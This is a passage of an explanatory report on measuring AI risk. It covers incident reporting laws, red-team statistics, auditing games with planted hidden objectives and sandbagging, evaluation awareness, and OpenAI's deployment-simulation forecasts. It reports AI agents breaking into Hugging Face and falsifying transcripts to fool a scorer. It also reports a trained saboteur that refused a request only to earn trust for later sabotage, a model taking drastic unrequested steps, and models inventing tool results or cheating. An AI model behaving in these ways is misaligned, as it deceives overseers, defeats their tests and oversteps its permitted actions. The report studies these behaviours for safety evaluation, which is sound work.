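Suppose, for illustration, that ten events like the Hugging Face break-in happened in a year and none led to a catastrophe. If each event had a 1 in 100 chance of causing one, there would be a catastrophe every ten years on average, and if the chance were 1 in 10,000, every thousand years. The probability that all ten events would be harmless is 90 per cent in the first case and 99.9 per cent in the second, so a year without a catastrophe hardly helps to decide between them. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the chance per event could still be as high as 26 per cent.

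Collecting more incidents would help only if they all had roughly the same chance of escalating, and a mistakenly submitted form clearly does not have the same chance as a break-in by hundreds of agents. The chance of escalation may also change with each new model, because developers have usually fixed the last known fault and added new abilities.

Nuclear analysts face the same lack of accidents and work around it by modelling the plant. A similar model for AI agents would list the remaining barriers between a break-in and a catastrophe and estimate how often each would fail. Developers can already measure some of the early steps. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product. This is useful for comparing how readily break-ins start under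 the two set-ups, but it doesn't estimate how a break-in would end.

Investigators could learn more by testing how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, before the Hugging Face investigation, METR had proposed that investigators ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI left that question out. Wijk and colleagues also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away. That was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the most informative experiment.

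Without this evidence, people have to use their own judgement about escalation. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That view may be right, but the investigation did not measure anything that would show how likely it is.

### The missing exposure count

The rate of precursors is also unknown, because AI developers don't publish full counts of incidents or of the opportunities for them. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

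He points out that if reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more of the failures, or use may have doubled. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year when agents carry out a million tasks, and 40 the next year, when agents carry out four million. The rate has halved, but anyone who sees only the incident counts will think the agents are becoming more dangerous.

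Self-driving cars avoid this problem when companies publish their mileage. In most other uses of AI, it is not even clear what to count. Santoro's hardest example is medicine, where exposure could be counted in model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an output, or patients whose care involves AI. Suppose each hospital stay involves 200 outputs and ten such decisions, and AI contributes to one injury per 1,000 stays. The injury rate could then be correctly reported as one per 200,000 outputs, one per 10,000 decisions or one per 1,000 stays.

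The Hugging Face case has the same difficulty. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. If the number was 30,000, about 1 in 43 joined the attack. But the agents influenced each other, and more than 90 per cent of those already using the board joined within a short time. So the attack is probably better counted as one event among all the comparable tests OpenAI has run, and outsiders do not know how many there have been.

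Public databases cannot fill this gap. The AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) together list thousands of harmful or potentially harmful events. Readers can use them to find unexpected kinds of failure and see whether the same kind appears at several companies. But the databases draw heavily on news reports, so their totals reflect press coverage more than risk. They would have contained nothing about OpenAI's message board in May, because no outsider knew it existed.

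Santoro advises a project by the AI Incident Database and two research groups that aims to sort types of incident by how far they have spread, from rare to endemic. It would use estimates of harm and of how widely people use the systems. This could work for common harms such as deepfakes, but not for a kind of failure that has never happened, because there would be no entries to sort.

### What developers have to report

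Most of what the public knows about these events comes from voluntary disclosures, although some reporting laws exist. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the law's threshold.

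The likely reason is that the law counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in injured nobody. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Someone could argue that the falsified transcripts qualify, but the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and may not have been trying to deceive OpenAI's staff.

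The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI criticises the rules for not requiring an outside investigation or making developers routinely share lessons with each other.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to enforce the rules. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that the law selects models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that a better test of risk would consider what an agent can do and where people use it. They also point out that after releasing a model for anyone to download, a developer cannot see what happens when others run it on their own computers.

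The US federal government became involved in October, after Anthropic's disclosure. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and said this was "not optional". The unit did not specify a penalty for not doing so, according to PJ Media. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents.

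Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for and compromises the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. OpenAI's message board would probably have qualified in May, at least once the agents used it to reach the internet. If OpenAI had reported it then, others could have asked about it six weeks before the break-in.

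### Proposals and objections

GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Its brief also recommends independent investigations of serious events, better ways of tracing agents to their developers, rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up checks that they have fixed the fault. These proposals would help most with discovery and correction. None of the brief's seven main recommendations covers reporting of exposure, such as how many tasks developers' agents perform with access to the internet. Adding this would take fairly little work, since developers already keep such records for billing and research, and it would give regulators a first estimate of how often precursors happen.

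The main objection to candid reporting is liability. As Hoefer points out, a good incident report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what someone suing the company would want. GovAI therefore suggests trying safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and honestly.

Aviation's confidential reporting system offers pilots a similar bargain, but it would be hard to copy for AI. NASA can hide a pilot among many thousands of others, but only a few companies could have had 700 agents attack another firm, so removing the company's name from such a report would hide very little. The aviation waiver also excludes accidents. A safe harbour for AI developers that covered real harm, such as the losses at Hugging Face, might protect the developer but disadvantage its victims.

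Secrecy is a more practical problem. Anthropic's October report withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave fewer details as a result. That is sensible in a public document, but other developers need the details to look for the same fault. Companies could share them with a government agency through a confidential channel, if they trusted the agency to keep them private.

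Voluntary reporting also penalises companies that look hard for problems. A developer that searches every transcript and publishes what it finds will appear more dangerous than one that does not search. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they want reporting to be less burdensome and conflicts of interest to be better documented.

Outside investigators also feel this pressure. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that companies should give neutral investigators the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety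 Board has after a crash. The board does not need an airline's invitation, so it can publish an unwelcome finding without losing access to the next accident.

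## Red-teaming and deliberately planted failures

Red teams search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, so people can learn about failures without waiting for a near miss. Red teams increasingly use other AI models to invent the situations and grade the results. AI developers publish the findings when they release a model, usually as evidence that it is safe enough to use.

A red team's success is easy to interpret. If a tester persuades a chatbot to give working instructions for a weapon, then the chatbot can do that, however well it behaves in other conversations. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may be sound or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. A clean X-ray is good evidence against a broken arm, since X-rays show most fractures, but poor evidence against a torn ligament. Likewise, a red team's failure to find a flaw is good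 evidence that the flaw is absent only if the team would probably have found it.

### What a clean set of tests is worth

Assessors usually measure this kind of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a dangerous model would pass the tests divided by the probability that an acceptable one would. They multiply the earlier odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio to get the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

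Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this to AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. The ratio for 520 harmless answers is:

(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

An assessor who began at even odds would still think there was a 44 per cent chance that the model was the dangerous one. If both failure rates were ten times higher, the same clean result would reduce that chance to 7 per cent. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many clean prompts an assessor would need when the acceptable model fails half as often as the dangerous one.

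| Failure rate of the dangerous model | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The last column would suit a regulator who starts at even odds that a model is dangerous and thinks that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

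Suppose a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts. For failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test that finds none cannot halve the odds that the model is dangerous. A failure at that rate would still happen about 14,000 times in a billion conversations, so these tests cannot come close to certifying that a catastrophe is rare enough.

Kaur assumed the failure rates and the limit of 100,000 prompts rather than measuring them. Kaur also chose the factor of two between the models, based on the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. If the alternative were a model that never failed, the boundary would be about 0.7 in 100,000.

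The calculation also requires the prompts to be roughly independent. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 whose answers had a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The rule for what counts as a failure also has to stay fixed. A stricter grader who counted borderline answers would see more failures, which might bring the rate above the boundary. But as with near misses, the grader would then need to know how often a borderline answer leads to real harm.

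One failure in 520 prompts suggests that a model's true failure rate is below 1 in 100, since a model with that rate should produce about five failures. But a single failure, if testers can reproduce it, is enough to show that the model can produce a dangerous answer.

### What a skilled search is worth

A skilled red team can do much better than a fixed list of prompts because it does not have to wait for failures to appear at their natural rate. Suppose a red-team search finds a failure in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or one ninth, and an assessor who started at even odds is left with a 10 per cent chance that the model is unsafe. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles or halves the odds. If the unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000, a fixed list would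 need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence.

The figures of 90 and 10 per cent are illustrative and do not describe any real red team, but the gap between them matters. A search that still finds failures in 90 per cent of unsafe models, but also in 85 per cent of safe ones, provides only about 0.6 bits of evidence when it finds nothing. We can learn little from the success rate of a red team's attacks unless we also know how often the same attacks succeed against a model that is safe to release.

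Attempts are easy to miscount. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has made one attempt rather than 100. A second independent attempt requires starting over, preferably with a different person.

To use this method, a developer has to know how often its search finds a flaw that is really there. Kaur recommends measuring this on a positive control, a model known to be dangerous in the relevant way. Developers often build such models, but almost none publish how well their searches do on them.

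### Auditing games

No model has caused a catastrophe, so researchers train models to have known flaws and see whether other people can find them. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. In an *auditing game*, one group plants a flaw and another investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is.

Sam Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated system that rated its answers, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden aim. Some teams looked for it with a tool that separates the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

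Three successes out of four are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent. All four teams examined the same model, so the result concerns a single flaw. The game also included no sound models, so it could not show how often the teams would have reported a flaw where there was none.

People cannot repeat a test once they know which behaviour was planted in the model, so researchers began using AI agents as auditors. An agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test from 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. Their agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any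 guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, averaging 51.3 per cent across the tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

Even if such an agent never reported a flaw in a sound model, a search that found nothing would provide about 0.6 bits of evidence at the lower success rate and 1.3 bits at the higher one, compared with 3.17 for Kaur's imaginary search. An assessor who initially put the probability of a flaw at 10 per cent would still put it at 6.7 or 4.5 per cent, respectively.

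A real audit is harder than this. The agent's instructions stated that there was a planted behaviour to find, but the auditor of a new model has to decide whether there is anything to find, and nobody can tell the auditor which of ten guesses is correct.

Repeating a search also helps less than these averages suggest, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. The chatting agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one model it noticed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 run of 16. At that rate, five independent runs would find the bias 28 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent if each run had the average 35.5 per cent chance of success. Changing the tool worked much better, since three of the tools raised the count from 1 run in 16 to 14 or 15.

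Including harmless decoys makes an auditing game more realistic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones with distracting habits. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. With new methods and another 80 person-hours, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got by accusing every model. The researchers warned that they had too few models and teams to estimate a detection rate.

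Removing sandbagging worked better than detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof.

Anthropic has tested its own release procedure in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the results and classified all five models correctly.

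In its own report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but lost them when it summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the examples by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Averages can easily hide a failure that is rare but serious. The game was also easy, and even there, catching all three saboteurs is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37 per cent.

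### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

The obvious objection to these games is that a flaw deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that developed naturally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found good evidence for this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared the internal activity of 33 model organisms with that of the original models on random web text.

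The differences often revealed the planted behaviour even though the text had nothing to do with it. For example, when a model had been taught false facts about baking, the differences pointed to words such as "culinary". An agent with access to this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated material into the training data removed most of the traces, so a tool that relies on them may be detecting narrow training rather than dangerous behaviour.

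Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in models, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations. They tried to make each version show its quirk equally often, so that no version would be easier to detect just because its quirk appeared more. The 61 resulting models still differed greatly in how well four tools for reading a model's internals could reveal the quirk. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise.

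But planted flaws are not always easier to catch. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined some of these models and another collection, and found that clumsy training can damage a model so that it repeats itself, for example, or cannot explain its answers. With one common tool, the planted behaviour tended to be easier to read in models that had kept more of their original abilities. This is only a correlation, but it means a badly made model organism can also make a tool look worse than it is. Taylor and colleagues suggested that their deliberately trained sandbaggers might be harder to catch than accidental ones, which might reason openly about what they were doing.

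So auditors cannot lower a detection rate on the assumption that planted flaws are easier to find, because nobody knows how large the correction should be, or even whether the rate should go up or down. The games are better for comparing tools and exposing weak ones. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer tool that can reveal a planted behaviour even when auditors do not know what triggers it, but the evidence for it also comes from controlled settings.

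A little evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's agents found unusual behaviours that the company had described in its report on Claude 4. This shows that the agent can find natural behaviours, but checking it against known ones does not measure how many others it would miss.

Better training methods would not solve the whole problem, because researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of. A high detection rate for 14 imagined behaviours is evidence about an unforeseen behaviour only if that behaviour is similar to them. Weinberg's accident trees had the same weakness, since nobody could test a branch that was missing.

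### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Similarly, if a driver slows down for every speed camera, the camera records don't show how fast that person drives elsewhere.

Running more tests does not solve the problem of a model recognising when it is being tested. If the model adopts one policy for everything it recognises as a test, all the results depend on that policy, as Kaur points out. This resembles Salako and Zhao's extreme case, where a thousand clean tests provide no more evidence than one. A positive control can also mislead, because a search that finds the flaw in most model organisms may find it much less often in a model that recognises the search.

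In a simulated emergency in Treutlein and colleagues' game, an employee ordered one of the saboteurs to release another AI model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered whether this was a test and noted that refusing might earn it trust that it could use for sabotage later. It then refused. Somebody who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

It is hard to know how often models recognise a test, because they do not always say so. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier work some models voiced suspicion in 17 to 21 per cent of audits, which is a lower bound on awareness. In another study, models compared transcripts of audits with transcripts of real use, and rated the audit as less realistic 95 per cent of the time. This is probably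 closer to an upper bound, because a model that can tell the two apart when asked may not have thought about it during the test.

### Making audits more realistic

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits harder to recognise. They worked with Petri, a program in which an auditor model invents a scenario and supplies all the messages and computer output that the tested model sees. In their main method, the auditor drafts several versions of each step and improves them using criticism from a copy of the tested model. They also tried running the tested model in the software that real coding agents use.

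To measure the results, the researchers showed each tested model an audit and a real transcript and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit about 50 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each model chose the audit before and after the auditor began revising its steps.

| Tested model | Ordinary audit | Revised audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
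| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

This is clear progress, but all four models still picked out the real transcript at least 74 per cent of the time. In coding tasks, combining the two methods worked better than either alone. Some of the improvement may be specific to this measure, because copies of the tested model helped revise the audits and also judged how realistic they were.

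The models also behaved differently in the revised, more realistic audits. Sonnet 4.6 went along with some harmful requests when they were part of routine work, although it had refused when the ordinary audits made the harm obvious. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour. In the ordinary audits it had often taken drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, but the situations that provoked these steps did not arise in the revised audits. An unrealistic audit can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

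Another approach is to begin with a real session and have the auditor continue it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares how realistic the session seems before and after the auditor takes over. The real transcripts used for comparison include some in which a model misbehaved, so that misbehaviour alone does not reveal that a transcript is from an audit.

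Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing power for longer audits in which the auditor could go back and try something else. The worst behaviour they found this way was more concerning than in the revised audits, but the conversations were less realistic. The longer audits might therefore be a better choice for finding new kinds of failure, but they would be a poor guide to how often those failures happen in real use.

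### Finding failures and counting them

Developers sometimes report red-teaming results as rates, but these rates depend on the situations the testers chose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's tests for four dangerous behaviours across 16 scenarios, each run 20 times. The model's entire score for one behaviour came from a single scenario, so a slightly different set of scenarios could have produced a score of zero. The developer sensibly considered the scores alongside evidence from real use.

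The auditor affects the rate too. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the behaviour an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background material the auditor receives. Two developers could therefore report different rates for the same model without either making a mistake.

Auditors could correct their counts if they knew what share of failures their audits catch. If an audit catches 30 per cent of failures and finds 12, the total is about 40. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) derives such a correction for a simplified model and shows that without a known detection rate, the count gives only a minimum for the total. The detection rate may also change as models improve. If the next model had 120 failures and the audit caught only 10 per cent of them, it would again find 12, and the two models would look equally safe.

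Outsiders have even less evidence, because developers usually control what outsiders can examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance for independent audits. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

A failure found by a red team is still real. Developers can reproduce it, look for its cause and try a fix before anyone gets hurt, which is a great advantage over learning from accidents. After the fix, they should search again with new inputs, since the model may have learned only to refuse the wording that exposed the flaw. But even a thorough search gives little evidence of how often the failure would happen in ordinary use, because the red team chose inputs that were likely to cause it.

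## Simulation tested against what happened later

A simulation can provide better evidence than red-teaming about how often a system will fail in ordinary use, but only if the simulated situations resemble those that will arise and the simulated system responds to them as the real one would.

Suppose engineers simulate how a dam will cope with the next century's storms. The result will be wrong if the real storms are heavier than the simulated ones, or if branches clog the real spillway and the simulation doesn't include that. Running the simulation a million times reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't correct either of these mistakes, because every run repeats them.

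The surest way to find such mistakes is to compare the simulation with what happens later. OpenAI has made this comparison for its chatbots' misbehaviour, and three economists have made it for a model meant to keep two American mortgage companies solvent.

### OpenAI's replayed conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates a new model's misbehaviour before the public uses it. The researchers take a random sample of the public's recent conversations with an older model and cut each one off just after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.

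An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour the researchers have not seen before, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. For each kind on the list, a grading model follows fixed instructions to identify examples among the replies. The share of replies it marks is the forecast rate for that kind. After the release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

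They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models had come out, to work out what it would have predicted. The test on GPT-5.4 was stricter. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. By then people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks, but nobody on the team looked at its real rates of misbehaviour until 21 April.

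OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the three models. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7.

### Predicting which way a rate will move

OpenAI's existing tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared these tests with the simulation on the nine kinds of harmful content that both covered. When the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the existing tests.

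These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts got seven. The methods gave different answers in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those concerned extremist content, which the prompts had never drawn out of any of the models, so the prompts could not predict a change. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate hardly moved, the simulation got 20 right and the prompts got 16. GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the researchers made forecasts without knowing the answers, and each method got seven out of nine right for it.

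The simulation therefore looks better than the old tests, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The simulation's clearest advantage is that it estimates how often a model will fail in use. A developer who learns that a model failed on 6 per cent of deliberately difficult prompts still has to guess how often people will send similar ones.

### The forecast that lost to no change

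The researchers had also registered a harder test. They expected the simulation to forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than simply assuming they would be the same as GPT-5.2's, but it did not.

They scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. If a behaviour occurred K times in N replies and the forecast rate was p, the penalty per reply was:

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

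The penalty is smallest when p equals the real rate, K/N. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, with every rate given per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicated was not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
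| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

For calculator hacking, which the next part explains, the simulation's penalty was about 0.0039, compared with 0.0033 for assuming no change. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty across all 20 was slightly higher. If neither method were better, luck would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

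The simulation would have come out ahead if not for one behaviour. It predicted a large fall in how often the model presented doubtful information as true, but the rate rose. Its most extreme error was on calculator hacking, but excluding that behaviour would still have left the simulation slightly behind.

Williams and colleagues nearly missed this result because they had first copied GPT-5.2's rate for that behaviour as 74 instead of 268, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. They found the mistake after seeing the real rates and reported that correcting it counted against their method. They also corrected an error in the comparison with the difficult prompts. The simulation still forecast rates better than the prompts did for six of nine behaviours, but they say this no longer counts as confirmation of their hypothesis.

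The median error for GPT-5.4, calculated from the published rates, was a factor of about 1.5 for both the simulation and the assumption of no change. Successive models resembled each other, so an error of that size is less impressive than it sounds.

The researchers point out that the simulation was closer than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. But nobody can know before a release which behaviours will change that much, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on those that do. A better argument for the simulation is that a developer mainly needs warning of changes, which that assumption can never provide. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

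### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a minor form of cheating in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ordinary ChatGPT conversations during the period they studied.

The researchers found that their automated audit would have discovered the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. This is one of the method's most promising results, because no one had written a test for the behaviour and real users had supplied the situations that provoked it. But the researchers ran the audit in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common, so they described the result as only limited evidence of what an audit can find.

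The method then made its worst forecast about the same behaviour. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it in about one reply in 59,000, but the real rate was about one in 2,800, 21 times as high.

To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on real conversations people had had with it. The situations were now correct, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated surroundings. Most of the largest errors remained. With perfect surroundings, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

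So the simulation failed mainly on the second condition, that the system must respond as it would in reality. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. The diagnosis is encouraging, because fixing software is easier than predicting what people will ask. But errors in the situations and errors in the surroundings sometimes partly cancelled each other out, so fixing only one can make a forecast worse.

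The researchers also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misalignment. They concluded that any new kind occurs in at most about 3 in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects any kind of misalignment that appears at least ten times in the sample. That assumption is generous, because automated auditors have often missed flaws that researchers planted.

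### Whether models recognise the simulation

To find out whether a model would recognise the simulation as a test, the researchers had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It said the same of 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

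The model's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. The model explicitly considered that it might be in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in such tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

This is a much better result than developers have achieved with invented scenarios, because everything in the simulated conversation is real except the final reply. But this advantage is limited to situations that people have already put a model in. A developer that wants to know what a model would do with control of a power grid has no such conversations to replay and must invent them.

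### Agents that use tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files or websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems would solve that problem, but it could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents. The second model could see what had happened in the original session, run commands on a copy of the code from that time, look up how tools had responded in other sessions, and read from some network services without changing them.

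A judge then saw the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and had to say which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 per cent with all of it, very close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar comparison for invented audits, the best figure was 26 per cent.

The judge was based on GPT-5.4, the same model that simulated the responses, so a different judge might do better. The original session is also a less useful guide when the new agent behaves very differently from the old one, as it is likely to do when its behaviour is most dangerous. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly by taking over a service for installing software. To reproduce this, the second model would have had to simulate weaknesses that OpenAI's engineers had overlooked. It would more likely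 have returned an ordinary response, ending the attack.

The method also replays only one reply or one final stage of a task at a time. The researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their chatbot forecasts. That may not hold when hundreds of agents exchange messages for days.

### Failures too rare to appear

The researchers say their method would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, and the audit would then have to notice it. Yet a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures.

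OpenAI does not expect the method, as used so far, to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. To measure rarer failures, the researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, which is one of several statistical approaches. They add that even this would not help if a new model has abilities it would have no reason to use in older conversations.

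A subtler weakness is that the same grading model produces both the forecast and the result. If it misses a kind of deception in the simulation, it will miss it in real conversations too, and the two rates will agree even though both leave it out. For many kinds of dishonesty, the grader relies on the tested model's written reasoning, which a future model might learn to disguise.

OpenAI also invented the method, ran the test and chose what to publish. It deserves credit for registering its forecasts and reporting that the main hypothesis failed, but only OpenAI can repeat the test in full, because the conversations are private. The researchers tried a partial substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for an outsider to tell common misbehaviour from rare. However,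 the outsider would not know whether WildChat works as well for another company's models.

### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Fatal crashes are too rare for a sample of ordinary driving to contain many, so Waymo began with crashes that had already happened. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started from every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 (*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, 2021). Waymo left out crashes its cars would not have faced, such as those outside the conditions in which they operated (Waymo, *Replaying real life*, 2021).

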